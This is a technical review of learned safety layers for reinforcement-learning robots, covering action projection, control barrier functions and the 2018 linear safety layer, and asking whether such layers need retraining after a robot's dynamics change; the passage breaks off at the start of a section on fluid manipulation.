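# Pre-trained safety layers for learning robots and whether they need retraining after deployment

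## What a safety layer is and what it must learn before use

A safety layer is software that sits between a robot's controller and its motors. It checks every action the controller outputs and, if the action would break a limit, changes it before the robot moves. Researchers also call it a safety filter or a shield. The limits apply to measurable quantities such as the torque on a joint, the angle of a leg or the distance to a wall. A safety layer can supervise any controller, including a person with a joystick. Controllers that learn especially need one. Without it, their safety depends on how well their training carries over to the place where the robot works, as Derajić (2026) points out in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*.

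Many safety layers are also partly learned. Engineers train them on data about how a particular robot's actions, in particular conditions, affect the quantities that must stay within limits. Later the robot wears, picks up loads and moves to new places, and it is not obvious whether the layer then needs retraining.

### Why trial and error breaks limits

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each time step, the robot's state is a list of numbers such as its position, heading and speed. The controller, called a policy, turns that state into an action, such as a set of motor torques. The robot moves, a reward signal scores its progress on the task, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time.

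An untrained policy acts more or less at random. It cannot distinguish an action that stops short of a wall from one that hits it, and the algorithm learns the difference only after the robot has tried both.

Subtracting a large penalty from the reward whenever the robot comes too close to danger works too late, as Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) explain in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*. The algorithm estimates a state's value from the rewards that follow it, so the robot has to break the limit often enough for the penalty to affect the value of the earlier choices that led there. They also tested penalties on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay clear of walls. They penalised the policy for coming within a set margin of a wall, tested six margins, and ran each setting ten times. At every margin, a significant share of the test episodes ended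 in a violation, and no single margin was best for all the tasks. In the spaceship tasks, the penalty made performance worse. The exact counts matter little now because these were small simulations with an algorithm of that time, but the argument that the robot must break the limit before it can learn from the penalty does not depend on the algorithm.

More refined methods have the same problem. Constrained reinforcement learning maximises reward subject to explicit limits, but according to *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024), such methods may have to violate the limits before they reach a safe policy, which makes them unsuitable for training directly on a physical machine. Another approach trains a safety critic, a function that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure later. According to *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field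 by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), a critic trained only on whether the robot failed can learn only from failures. Old data can sometimes supply those failures, and a signal that measures the distance to failure also allows the critic to learn from near misses. Either way, the data must come from a real or simulated robot that failed or came close to failing.

### The projection problem

A safety layer gets around this by bringing in information about the limits from outside the trial and error. Some layers switch to a backup controller when they detect danger. Others keep as much of the policy's action as they can, and this is action projection. In state s the policy outputs the action π(s), and the layer solves

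minimise ½‖a − π(s)‖² over all actions a, subject to cᵢ(s, a) ≤ Cᵢ for i = 1, …, K.

The first expression measures how far a candidate action a is from the policy's action. Each cᵢ(s, a) is the value that one safety signal, such as a joint's torque, will have after the robot takes action a in state s, and Cᵢ is the limit on that signal. (A minimum distance fits the same form with the signs reversed.) If the policy's action already meets every constraint, the layer leaves it unchanged. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) describe this closest-point method as especially common for continuous actions. They assume that the safe actions form a convex set, one without dents or gaps, so that there is exactly one closest safe action. They also exclude states with no safe action, because the problem has no solution there.

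For example, a robot is rolling towards a wall 0.6 metres away and must stay at least 0.3 metres from it. The safety layer runs every half second. The policy outputs a speed of 1 metre per second, which would leave a gap of only 0.1 metres before the layer runs again. The fastest speed that leaves 0.3 metres is 0.6 metres per second, so the layer sends that speed to the motors instead.

The calculation is easy only because we already know, without any sensor measuring it, that a speed command in metres per second moves this robot half that many metres in one step. If the robot is on a slope where the same command carries it 1.5 times as far, the "safe" speed of 0.6 metres per second leaves it 0.15 metres from the wall, and the layer approves an action that breaks the safety limit. Sensors measure only the current safety signal. The projection problem needs the signal's value after an action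 the robot has not yet taken, so the layer needs a model to predict it.

While a policy is still learning, projection can hide how far its commands were from safe. In the example, commands of 0.8 and 1 metre per second both become 0.6 and earn the same reward, so the algorithm gets no information about which was further from safe. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. A common remedy is to subtract from the reward in proportion to the size of the correction. In their experiments with a small drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results by penalising the squared size of the correction.

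### Where the model comes from

The model can come from an engineer, who writes down the equations of motion and measures the robot's masses, lengths and motor strengths. The filter of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues uses a nominal model of this kind and a bound on its error. It accepts an action only if the limits will hold for every error within the bound. This approach needs no training data, but the model must be reasonably accurate and the bound must cover its actual error. For some robots, an engineer can also write down the constraints in advance.

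The other source is data. The robot, or a simulation of it, takes many actions while a computer records the state before and after each one, and a neural network learns from these records how actions change the state. Dalal and colleagues did this with 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. They predicted only the safety signals rather than the whole next state, and they kept the model linear in the action so that the projection reduces to a short formula. This collecting and fitting happens before the robot starts to learn or perform its task, in what is called the pre-learning phase or, in most papers, pre-training.

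The pre-learning phase can break limits too, because it uses random actions, which are also what an untrained policy produces. Dalal and colleagues ended each episode as soon as a limit was broken. They compare this to industrial plants, where a cautious backup controller takes over when a reading gets too high. They also note that many plants already have logs of past operation to learn from.

A safety layer can also combine the two sources. Derajić starts from an engineer's model of the robot, computes which states are safe in many example surroundings, and trains a network to reproduce the answers quickly. The network still has to be trained before use, but its training data comes from these calculations.

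### Looking further than one step

Safety layers in the style of 2018 try to prevent a violation only at the next time step. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues object that a robot can stay within the limits for the next half second and still be unsafe. Dalal and colleagues offered a partial answer, which was to set the limit a little early so that the robot has room to slow down. This works when that room is larger than the robot's stopping distance, which may be long for a fast or heavy robot.

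Derajić uses the example of a car heading for a wall, which can be metres away and still unable to stop in time. If its speed is v and its strongest braking is B, it needs v²/(2B) metres to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) with braking of 8 metres per second squared, that is 25 metres, so the car is already unsafe when it is 24 metres from the wall, even though it has not crashed.

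The safe set is the set of states from which the robot can still avoid failure indefinitely. A safety value function assigns a number to every state, zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. For the approaching car at distance d, with speed v and maximum braking deceleration B, h = d − v²/(2B) is a safety value function. It is the gap that would remain if the driver braked as hard as possible starting now.

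A control barrier function is a safety value function that also limits how fast the robot may use up its margin. In the standard definition of Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, every state must offer at least one available action for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, with γ a positive constant. Far from the edge of the safe set, h may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all. With γ set to 1 per second, the car at 20 metres per second may coast as long as it is at least 45 metres from the wall. At 40 metres it must brake at 2 metres per second squared or more, at 30 metres the minimum is 6, and at 25 metres it is the full 8.

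A safety layer uses this inequality as the constraint in its projection problem. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) reports that for many robots the calculation can run more than a hundred times a second. If noise or a small modelling error pushes the robot just outside the safe set, the constraint steers it back in.

Finding h is the hard part. For the car it takes one line of school physics. For a general robot, engineers can compute it by working backwards from the failure states over a grid of all possible states, a method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the method becomes impractical at around five or six, and even small problems take seconds to minutes. Neural networks can handle more variables, but a low error on test data does not guarantee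 that they are accurate at states between the tested ones or in conditions outside the training data. And h depends on B, the strength of the brakes, so a layer that looks further ahead still needs a correct model.

### What can change after deployment

Any safety guarantee applies only under stated conditions. Hsu and colleagues use the self-driving industry's term "operational design domain" for the range of conditions, such as terrain, weather and traffic, in which a system has to work safely. Five things can make a robot's conditions differ from those its safety layer was built for.

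- The task can change. In principle this should not matter, since Hsu and colleagues show that an ideal filter needs no information about the robot's goal. A learned layer is on weaker ground, because a new task may take the robot into states that were rare in the training data.
- The policy can change, because it goes on learning or because someone replaces it. A model of how actions move a safety signal does not depend on who chose the actions, so it should survive this if its data was varied enough. Trouble can also run the other way. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) deals with policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movement after training on demonstrations. A filter's corrections can push such a policy into situations unlike any demonstration, and the remedy there is more diverse demonstrations for the policy, with no change to the filter.
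- The robot's dynamics can change. AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, give an unknown payload, a gust of wind and a change in tyre grip as examples, and write that a filter is "only as trustworthy as the dynamics model" inside it.
- The surroundings can change. A safe set that someone computed for one arrangement of obstacles is valid for that arrangement only.
- The constraint itself can change, for instance when an operator lowers a permitted temperature. In the projection problem the limit Cᵢ is a number outside the learned model, and anyone can edit it. A precomputed safe set has the old limit built in.

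### Four ways of updating

Papers on this subject often report that a safety layer adapts "without retraining", but they use the phrase for several quite different procedures. The car example shows how these differ. Suppose the car's brakes wear, so that B drops from 8 to 5 metres per second squared and the stopping distance at 20 metres per second grows from 25 to 40 metres.

At a minimum, a layer can feed fresh measurements to a fixed model. If a lorry parks in front of the wall, the sensor measures a smaller d and the same formula still gives the right answer. Derajić's networks do a more elaborate version of this, taking the current sensor picture or a list of detected obstacles as input. One of them handles a varying number of moving obstacles without changing its weights. But fresh measurements of d don't correct the formula's outdated assumption about the brakes. At 30 metres, the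 formula still gives a margin of 5 metres, when the car is 10 metres short of the distance it needs to stop.

Re-estimation fits a few coefficients to recent data without changing any network weights. For the car, software would recalculate B from the last few times the driver braked. AL-Sunni and colleagues use a similar method that selects from up to 250,000 candidate models of the robot. Their filter scores each model by how well it predicted the last few movements, and allows an action only if it satisfies the barrier condition under every model that scores near the best. In simulated flights with sudden wind reversals and an unknown load, their drone reached its goal safely from every random starting point, compared with 0 to 88 percent of starting points for the adaptive and robust methods they compared it with. The guarantee holds only if at least one of the high-scoring models does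 not overestimate how safe an action is. The drone cannot check this in flight, so the researchers chose the score cut-off by experiment.

Recomputation solves for the safe set again, using a known model and new measurements. This is trivial for the car, where it means redrawing the boundary between safe and unsafe states with B = 5, but for a robot it means repeating the computationally intensive grid calculation or a shortened form of it. Tonkens and colleagues refine an existing approximate value function while the robot is running, and have used this method to adapt ground vehicles and quadcopters to new obstacles and wind. Recomputation works for changes that the robot can sense and the model can represent.

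Retraining changes the weights of a learned model using new data. If a network had learned from examples how the old brakes behaved, with no input or coefficient for B, there would be nothing to re-estimate and no equation to solve again. Retraining can in principle handle changes that nobody planned for, but it needs data from the changed conditions. Without a good simulation, the robot has to gather that data while its safety layer is still wrong.

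## The 2018 safety layer that is trained once

The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues is the simplest case, because its weights never change after pre-training. An engineer fits a small model to recorded data, attaches the layer to the policy and then starts reinforcement learning. Several later benchmarks include this layer. Its arithmetic is simple enough that one can work out by hand what happens when the robot's dynamics change and the model stays the same.

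### A linear model of each safety signal

Dalal and colleagues designed the layer for physical systems such as robot arms, vehicles and the cooling plant of a data centre. In these systems temperatures, angles and distances change smoothly, and adjusting one action, or a few in a row, is usually enough to keep them within limits. For each safety signal i, the predicted next value is

cᵢ(s, a) ≈ c̄ᵢ(s) + gᵢ(s) · a.

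Here c̄ᵢ(s) is the signal's present value, which a sensor measures. The action a is a list of numbers, one for each motor, and gᵢ(s) is a list of the same length. Each entry of gᵢ(s) is a sensitivity, the amount the signal rises per unit of the matching entry in a. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

A neural network calculates gᵢ(s) from the state, so the sensitivity can vary between states. In any given state, doubling the action doubles the predicted change.

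The training data are records of a state s, an action a and the state s′ that followed. Training looks for the network weights that minimise

Σ [ c̄ᵢ(s′) − ( c̄ᵢ(s) + gᵢ(s) · a ) ]²,

which is the squared difference between the measured and the predicted next value, summed over all records. Each signal has its own network. Since it doesn't matter who chose the actions, the records can come from human operators or from old control software whose behaviour nobody can write down as a formula.

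The researchers first tried a more general network that took the state and the action together as input, with no linear restriction. It corrected unsafe actions, but the computer had to search for a correction by gradient descent at every time step. The search was slow and numerically unstable, it could stop at a solution that was not the best, and each constraint added another setting to tune. With the linear model, a formula gives the correction directly.

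### The closed-form correction

The constraints in the projection problem now require that c̄ᵢ(s) + gᵢ(s) · a stays at or below the limit Cᵢ for every signal. Suppose that the policy's action would break just one limit. The shortest way back runs along gᵢ(s), because the predicted signal changes fastest in that direction. Subtracting λ times gᵢ(s) from the action lowers the prediction by λ times gᵢ(s) · gᵢ(s). The reduction has to equal the predicted excess, so

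λᵢ = max{ 0, [ gᵢ(s) · π(s) + c̄ᵢ(s) − Cᵢ ] / [ gᵢ(s) · gᵢ(s) ] }.

The top of the fraction is the amount by which the signal would exceed its limit if the policy's action went ahead. If there is no excess, λᵢ is zero. Mathematicians call λᵢ a Lagrange multiplier. The layer calculates one for each constraint, picks the constraint j with the largest, and outputs

a* = π(s) − λⱼ gⱼ(s).

This takes three lines of code and very little computing time. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a maximum of 1,250 control steps per second with the layer on an ordinary desktop computer, compared with 2,000 for a policy without one.

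The formula assumes that at most one constraint is active, meaning that only one limit determines the corrected action. Dalal and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for a robot avoiding walls, since one wall is normally the closest, and they saw no problems in corners. For other systems, they suggest checking every combination of a few constraints, or merging two distances into one signal by taking the smaller. They tried merging on their easiest task and got similar results.

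Picking the largest multiplier can also select the wrong constraint when signals have different units. Suppose one constraint has sensitivity 1 and allows actions up to 0, while another has sensitivity 0.1 and allows actions up to 0.5. A proposed action of 1 gives multipliers of 1 and 5, so the rule picks the second constraint and outputs 0.5, which violates the first. Comparing λᵢ times the length of gᵢ(s), the size of each correction, would pick the first. The two rules agree when every signal is a distance with a similar sensitivity, as with walls around a ball.

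The assumption that only one constraint is active at a time fails with several robots, because if robot A is about to hit robot B, then B is also about to hit A. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021) kept the linear model but solved the full projection problem numerically for three simulated robots. For states in which no action satisfies every constraint, they added a relaxed version that can exceed a limit by an amount ε ≥ 0, at a penalty of 1,000 times ε. This version always has a solution and exceeds limits as little as it can. In normal conditions, the robots never collided during training or testing, with or without the relaxation, in ten runs of 8,000 episodes each.

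### Four simulated tasks

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In the two ball tasks, the policy must keep a ball close to a target that jumps to a new random place every two seconds. It does this by setting the ball's velocity, along a line in one task and in three dimensions in the other. The episode ends if the ball leaves the range from 0 to 1 on any axis. The safety layer uses tighter limits of 0.1 and 0.9 to leave room for error.

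The spaceship tasks are harder because the policy sets the engines' thrust, and the ship keeps moving after the thrust stops. One task takes place in a corridor between two parallel walls and the other in a diamond-shaped arena with four walls. The policy earns 1,000 points for reaching the target and nothing otherwise, and touching a wall ends the episode. The limits lie 0.05 units in front of the walls, and the corridor is 1 unit wide.

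For each task, the researchers recorded the 1,000 episodes of random actions and trained one network per constraint, for which a single hidden layer of 10 neurons was enough. They then trained the policy with DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm whose policy outputs one definite action for each state. They compared three versions, each with ten random seeds: DDPG alone, DDPG with the best of the six penalty margins, and DDPG with the safety layer.

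With the layer, no violations occurred in any of the ten runs on any of the four tasks, and learning was much faster. In the spaceship tasks, only the version with the layer learned to reach the target, because without it the ship kept hitting walls and restarting before it found any reward. DDPG alone learned reasonably well in the one-dimensional ball task, and the penalty helped in both ball tasks, but the layer gave the highest reward in both. Videos of training show the layer correcting the ship less often as the policy learned to avoid the walls by itself.

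The zero counts collisions in evaluation episodes, which alternated with the training episodes. A ball at 0.95 has passed the layer's limit but has not collided, so it does not add to the count. The zero also excludes the pre-training episodes, any of which could end in a violation. Dalal and colleagues do not report how many did.

### Why low prediction error was a poor guide

Dalal and colleagues also tried a second way of collecting data, in which they drew one random action at the start of each episode and held it until the end, instead of drawing a new action at every step. The networks trained on this data predicted the safety signals more accurately on held-out records, but the safety layer built from them performed worse. The researchers conclude that broad exploration during data collection matters more than low prediction error.

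They don't test why, but the spaceship example suggests a likely reason. Under constant thrust, the ship soon moves in the direction of the thrust, so the thrust predicts the next position very well, even though most of the movement comes from speed the ship has already built up. The formula has no separate term for this speed, so the network attributes the movement to the current action and greatly overestimates what reversing the engines would achieve in one step. The error on similar records is low because they contain none of the sudden reversals that make up corrections near a wall.

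A deployed safety layer may need retraining even when its old model fits the robot's records well. A robot that repeats the same movements every day can produce records that match the model, even if the model would be wrong about an emergency correction the robot has never had to make.

### "Once per task" and "no benefit"

The 2018 paper contains two statements about retraining. One is that pre-training happens "once per task", where a task is one simulated setting with its own walls. The two spaceship tasks have the same controls but different layouts, and each had its own data and networks. Dalal and colleagues did not try the corridor's networks in the arena, so their results do not show whether a trained layer works in a new place, even with the same robot.

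The 2018 paper also reports that training the model further while the policy was learning "showed no benefit", but gives no figures. The pre-trained layer already had zero violations, so further training could not have reduced the number. The ball and the spaceship also followed the same equations in every episode. One round of training can be enough when random data cover a small task well and the dynamics stay the same. The finding is not evidence about a robot whose motor has worn or whose load has changed.

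When Zhang and colleagues built the layer into a toolkit for comparing algorithms, they trained the linear model continually alongside the policy instead of once, citing distribution shift. As a policy improves, it spends time in states that random actions rarely reach, so the early data can become unrepresentative even when the robot does not change. They report results only for the continually trained version, so their comparison does not show how much the extra training helped.

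### Changing the dynamics by hand

The following example is an illustration. It uses the limits of the one-dimensional ball task and invented sensitivities.

A ball is at position 0.85. The layer's limit is 0.9 and the wall is at 1. The learned sensitivity is 0.1, so an action of 1 should move the ball by 0.1. The policy proposes an action of 1, which gives a predicted position of 0.95, or 0.05 over the limit. The multiplier is 0.05 / 0.1² = 5, and the corrected action is 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the model is right, the ball moves by 0.05 and stops at 0.9.

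If the true sensitivity has risen to 0.2, perhaps because someone fitted a stronger motor, the layer still sends 0.5, but the ball moves by 0.1 and ends at 0.95, past the limit but short of the wall. At the next step the sensor measures 0.95. If the policy proposes 1 again, the multiplier is 15 and the corrected action is −0.5, which takes the ball back to 0.85. The ball swings back and forth across the limit for as long as the policy keeps pushing towards the wall, but it does not collide.

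If the true sensitivity is 0.4, the same corrected action of 0.5 moves the ball by 0.2, to 1.05. The ball hits the wall on the first step, before the sensor has measured anything unusual.

A reversed motor is worse, because the layer may not intervene at all. Suppose the true sensitivity is −0.1, so a command to move left moves the ball right. The policy learned with the old motor, so it proposes −1 to back away from the wall. The layer predicts a position of 0.75 and leaves the action unchanged, but the ball moves to 0.95. The policy proposes −1 again, and the layer predicts 0.85 and again leaves the action unchanged. The ball moves to 1.05 and hits the wall, although the layer predicted that both actions would satisfy the constraint.

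In two of these cases, one step gives enough information to correct the model. With the stronger motor, the layer predicted a movement of 0.05 and the sensor measured 0.1, so the true sensitivity must be twice the learned one. With the reversed motor, an action of −1 moved the ball by +0.1, so the sensitivity is −0.1. If software put that number into the formula before the second step, the correction would change the proposed −1 to +0.5, and the ball would move back to 0.9. The frozen layer does not use these measurements to update its model. But when the sensitivity is 0.4, the collision happens before the first prediction can be compared with a measurement, so no update based on the robot's own experience could prevent it.

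### How much error the margin can cover

The example follows a general bound. Let g be the learned sensitivity and g* the true one, and suppose that the layer has chosen an action a that satisfies its constraint, so that c̄ + g · a ≤ C. The signal's actual next value is

c̄ + g* · a = ( c̄ + g · a ) + ( g* − g ) · a ≤ C + ‖g* − g‖ ‖a‖.

The overshoot past the limit is therefore at most the error in the sensitivity, ‖g* − g‖, times the size of the action, ‖a‖. If the wall lies a distance m beyond the limit, the robot cannot hit it in the next step as long as ‖g* − g‖ ‖a‖ ≤ m.

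For the ball, m is 0.1. If actions range from −1 to 1, the margin covers an error of up to 0.1, so it covers true sensitivities from 0 to 0.2. A ball with sensitivity 0.2 is at the edge of that range. If it starts at 0.8, the layer would leave an action of 1 unchanged because the predicted position is exactly 0.9, and the ball would just touch the wall. The margin does not cover sensitivities of 0.4 or −0.1.

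An engineer can use the bound by widening the margin, restricting the size of the actions, or updating the model to keep the sensitivity error small. The first two work without retraining, but they reduce performance because the robot has to stay further from the wall or move more slowly. They also require the engineer to know in advance how large the error could become.

The bound assumes that only the action changes the signal. This is roughly true of the ball, whose velocity the policy sets directly. But the spaceship keeps gliding when its engines are off, even though the action is zero and the formula predicts no movement. The margin must therefore also include the ship's speed times the length of a time step, plus wind and anything else the linear formula leaves out.

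Inertia also changes which errors are dangerous. A weaker motor does not endanger the ball, which stops when the command is zero. A spaceship needs its engines to stop, so weaker engines lengthen its stopping distance, as worn brakes did for the car. The margin has to cover that extra distance too. In the 2018 tests, a margin of 0.05 was enough for a ship whose engines always worked.

### Later tests of the layer

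Later tests of the layer on more complicated robots gave mixed results. The benchmark *GUARD* (2023) compares it with a successor, the Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), which drops the linear restriction. The linear model was highly effective for a simulated drone and a three-joint arm, but on a four-legged robot, the Ant, it became less accurate and violations rose sharply. Averaged over all the robots, the layer failed to produce safe policies in most tasks. Pre-training in *GUARD* took up the first third of all training, during which a policy with no safety constraints collected the data.

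*Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the layer did not reduce violations during training at all. The explanation is again that the linear approximation fails for highly nonlinear dynamics. The paper adds that the layer cannot guarantee that a safe action exists.

Zhang and colleagues ran the layer on six tasks with five random seeds each. The table gives the percentage of time steps with a violation, for the layer and for the same learning algorithm without any protection.

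| Task | Testing, no layer | Testing, with layer | Training, no layer | Training, with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 95.3 | 12.7 | 62.6 | 8.0 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 12.9 | 7.0 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| Quadrotor following a path | 48.4 | 18.8 | 42.2 | 39.4 |
| Point robot among hazards | 5.4 | 5.2 | 12.8 | 5.8 |
| Arm pushing a cube past an obstacle | 12.6 | 6.3 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
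| Driving in traffic | 3.8 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 4.0 |

In testing, the layer reduced violations on every task, though sometimes only slightly, and never brought them close to zero. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to errors in the linear approximation and to the layer looking only one step ahead. This benchmark is harsher than a fair test of the original design would be. Its safety signal is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, so it gives no advance warning, whereas Dalal and colleagues built their model for signals that change gradually, such as distance. The training figures also include a warm-up period in which the layer was still learning and did not correct any actions.

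USL, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in the same paper, did much better. It estimates violations over many future steps, trains the policy to avoid them, and then adjusts each action in up to 20 small steps. On the quadrotor task, it had violations in 0.2 percent of test steps. The adjustment alone was not enough. Without the policy training, violations on the speed-limit task rose from 0.6 to 38.9 percent, three times the figure for the linear layer.

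*Learning to be Safe* (2020) replaces the 2018 layer's one-step prediction with a critic that looks further ahead. *CAPSULE* (2026), which also pre-trains its model on recorded data, found that a group of models linear in the action predicted the behavior of simulated robots about as well as fully nonlinear ones. The 2018 layer's difficulties may therefore come only partly from linearity, and partly from the lack of a term for how the robot moves when it takes no action.

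None of these comparisons changed the robot's dynamics after pre-training. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues came closest, with one experiment that gave their three robots a random push after every step to mimic a mismatch between the simulation and the real world, and another that started the robots in unsafe positions. They report only very rare violations with the relaxed version of the constraints. However, a random push is a milder problem than a changed motor because it adds noise to the outcome but leaves the learned sensitivities correct. A reversed or stronger motor makes every prediction wrong in the same way.

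Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) could have tested directly whether the 2018 layer still works after a robot changes. Their simulator, *safe-control-gym*, can change a robot's mass and dimensions, and they included the layer with its weights frozen after pre-training. With the dynamics unchanged, a policy with the layer eventually kept a cart and pole within limits about as well as two methods that start from an engineer's approximate model, but it needed far more training data. When the researchers varied the pole's length to see which controllers could cope, they left the safety layer out.

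*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) studies this kind of change, but its comparison includes USL and not the original 2018 layer.

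## Models learned from logged data and then frozen

The 2018 linear layer has no term for how a robot moves when it takes no action. *CAPSULE* (April 2026) adds that term and an estimate of how far each prediction may be off. It also argues that a safety layer's model should finish learning before the policy starts, because a model that is still changing makes training unstable.

### A model with drift and noise

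The *CAPSULE* model predicts how the robot's whole state changes in one time step:

s′ − s ≈ f(s) + g(s) · a, with a typical error of σ(s).

The drift f(s) is the change that happens when the action is zero, such as the gliding of a spaceship with its engines off. The sensitivity g(s) has the same role as in the 2018 layer. Engineers call this form control-affine because the prediction is linear in the action, even if f and g are complicated functions of the state.

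Neural networks calculate f, g and σ. Training looks for the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable, assuming normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ(s). The fitted σ is large where the recorded outcomes scatter widely around the prediction. The developers let σ depend only on the state because adding the action made learning harder and gave poor estimates from limited data.

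The *CAPSULE* paper trains several copies of the model, called an ensemble, and averages their f, g and σ. Ensembles are usually also used to detect unreliable predictions, because the copies tend to disagree where data is thin. The paper's uncertainty estimate averages only the σ values and leaves this disagreement out, although the paper describes it as covering total uncertainty. Suppose three copies predict speed changes of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, each with a σ of 0.05. The averaged σ is still 0.05, although the predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.16. The estimate can therefore be too small where the model has seen the least data.

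### The margin and the slack variable

*CAPSULE* uses a step-by-step version of the barrier condition, in which the next value of h must be at least (1 − α) times its current value, so the robot may use up at most a fraction α of its remaining safety margin in each step. Before checking this condition, the layer shifts the predicted state by p · σ(s), where p is a chosen number of standard deviations.

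One of the test robots is the Hopper, a simulated single leg with a speed limit of about 0.74, as Tayal, Tayal and colleagues report in *V-OCBF* (2025). The other numbers in this example are invented. The Hopper is moving at 0.70, so h, the limit minus the speed, is 0.04. With α = 0.5, h must still be at least 0.02 after the next step, which means a speed of at most 0.72. The model predicts a drift of +0.01 and a gain of 0.1 per unit of action. With σ = 0.005 and p = 2, the margin is 0.01. The condition is then

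0.70 + 0.01 + 0.1a + 0.01 ≤ 0.72,

so the action can be at most 0. Without the margin it could be 0.1.

The published formula subtracts the margin from the predicted state. This is cautious for a distance to a wall, but it makes the check less cautious for a speed. An engineer who defines h as the limit minus the speed therefore has to add the margin to the predicted speed, as here.

Sometimes no action satisfies the constraint. If the Hopper is toppling forwards and the drift is +0.15, even the strongest braking action of −1 gives a cautious estimate of 0.76. As in the multi-robot version of the 2018 layer, the constraint can then be violated by an amount ε, called the slack, which must be at least 0.04 in this case. The layer minimises the squared size of the correction plus k · ε², where k is a large number.

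With a squared penalty, ε can be slightly above zero even when a safe action exists, although the paper says it is exactly zero. If a correction of 0.5 is needed, one unit of action changes h by one unit, and k is 1,000, the optimal solution corrects by 0.4995 and leaves the other 0.0005 as slack. This slack is tiny compared with the likely model error, but the constraint is not strictly hard.

The robot's final action also includes the output of a second network, the compensator, which learns to reproduce the safety layer's past corrections so that the layer has less to correct. The policy and the compensator keep learning throughout, while the dynamics model and its σ stay frozen.

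### Fewer violations, but an untested reason

The developers pre-trained the model on a million recorded transitions and then trained the policy for another million steps, with five random seeds. They used the simulated Hopper, two-legged Walker and HalfCheetah robots from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. The robots earn reward for moving fast and incur a cost at every step above the speed limit. The baselines were TRPO-Lag, PPO-Lag and FOCOPS, constrained reinforcement learning algorithms that limit the average cost, with the limit set to zero.

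*CAPSULE* had the fewest violations on the Hopper and substantially fewer than the baselines on the other two robots. TRPO-Lag earned higher returns on the Hopper and the Walker but broke the speed limit far more often. On the HalfCheetah, where an episode continues after the robot falls over, every method had many more violations, and *CAPSULE* earned about as much as the baselines. The paper plots these results without giving exact figures. Unlike *CAPSULE*, the baselines started without the million recorded transitions, and the comparison leaves out any violations that occurred while collecting that data.

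The developers froze the model because, they argue, online learning gives the layer unstable estimates of the dynamics, which can make the policy diverge and explore unsafely. This is plausible because a poor early model produces poor corrections, the policy adapts to them, and the next round of training data comes from that policy. Comparing the same layer with a frozen model and with one that learns alongside the policy would test this, but *CAPSULE* doesn't include that comparison. It does compare control-affine and fully nonlinear models, but this tests the form of the model, not when it learns.

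For the instability, they cite *Robust Model Based Reinforcement Learning Using L1 Adaptive Control* (Sung, Karumanchi and colleagues, 2024). That paper reports a failure on the HalfCheetah when the researchers replaced an unrestricted model with a control-affine one. But the algorithm learned both models online, so online learning cannot explain the difference. Sung and colleagues attribute the failure to the robot's complex nonlinear dynamics, which the control-affine form could not represent.

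Their own method retrains an unrestricted network throughout. It uses a straight-line approximation around the current action and replaces it whenever the error gets too large. Another controller estimates the remaining error at every step and compensates for it. On the HalfCheetah, this raised the average reward from 2,367 to 2,589, and from 1,920 to 2,516 when the researchers added noise to the actions. The results varied by around 1,000 between runs, so the gains are uncertain, but the source that *CAPSULE* cites is mostly an example of online learning that works.

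### A direct comparison on a drone

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It tests one safety layer with online and offline learning. An engineer's model describes the robot, and a small network learns whatever that model leaves out, such as the force of the wind. The online version retrains the network about twice a second while the robot moves, and the offline version trains it beforehand and then keeps it fixed. Both versions keep recalculating the safety margin from recent prediction errors.

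In simulation, neither version let the robot get too close to an obstacle in any of six set-ups, with ten trials each. In some set-ups, a hidden force kept switching between pulling the robot in and pushing it away. The online version was more cautious. With one obstacle and the switching force, it kept the robot an average of 0.36 metres from the edge of the forbidden zone, compared with 0.16 metres for the offline version.

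The researchers then flew a 38-gram drone around two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second, with five trials per version.

| Version | Time spent too close (%) | Average distance from the forbidden zone (m) |
|---|---|---|
| No learned model, worst-case bound | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Online, learning starts after about 4 seconds | 1.43 | 0.18 |
| Online, learning starts after about 20 seconds | 0.38 | 0.16 |
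| Offline, 150 seconds of data | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Offline, a further 150 seconds of data | 1.38 | 0.12 |

An online model that starts with very little data causes trouble, as *CAPSULE* warns, but after about 20 seconds of flight it performed as well as the offline model. More offline data did not make the drone safer, because it flew closer to the obstacles. Each model had only five trials, so the small differences may be due to chance. The offline data came from the same wind as the test, so the frozen model was never out of date.

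### Fresh measurements for a fixed network

*Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses "online" in a different sense. The filter is for robots that move floating objects by pushing the water around them, and Li, Hu and colleagues tested it in FluidLab, a fluid simulator. In one task, the robot uses a water jet to push a cube into a target region. In the other, it paddles with a spatula until two objects are less than 0.2 units apart.

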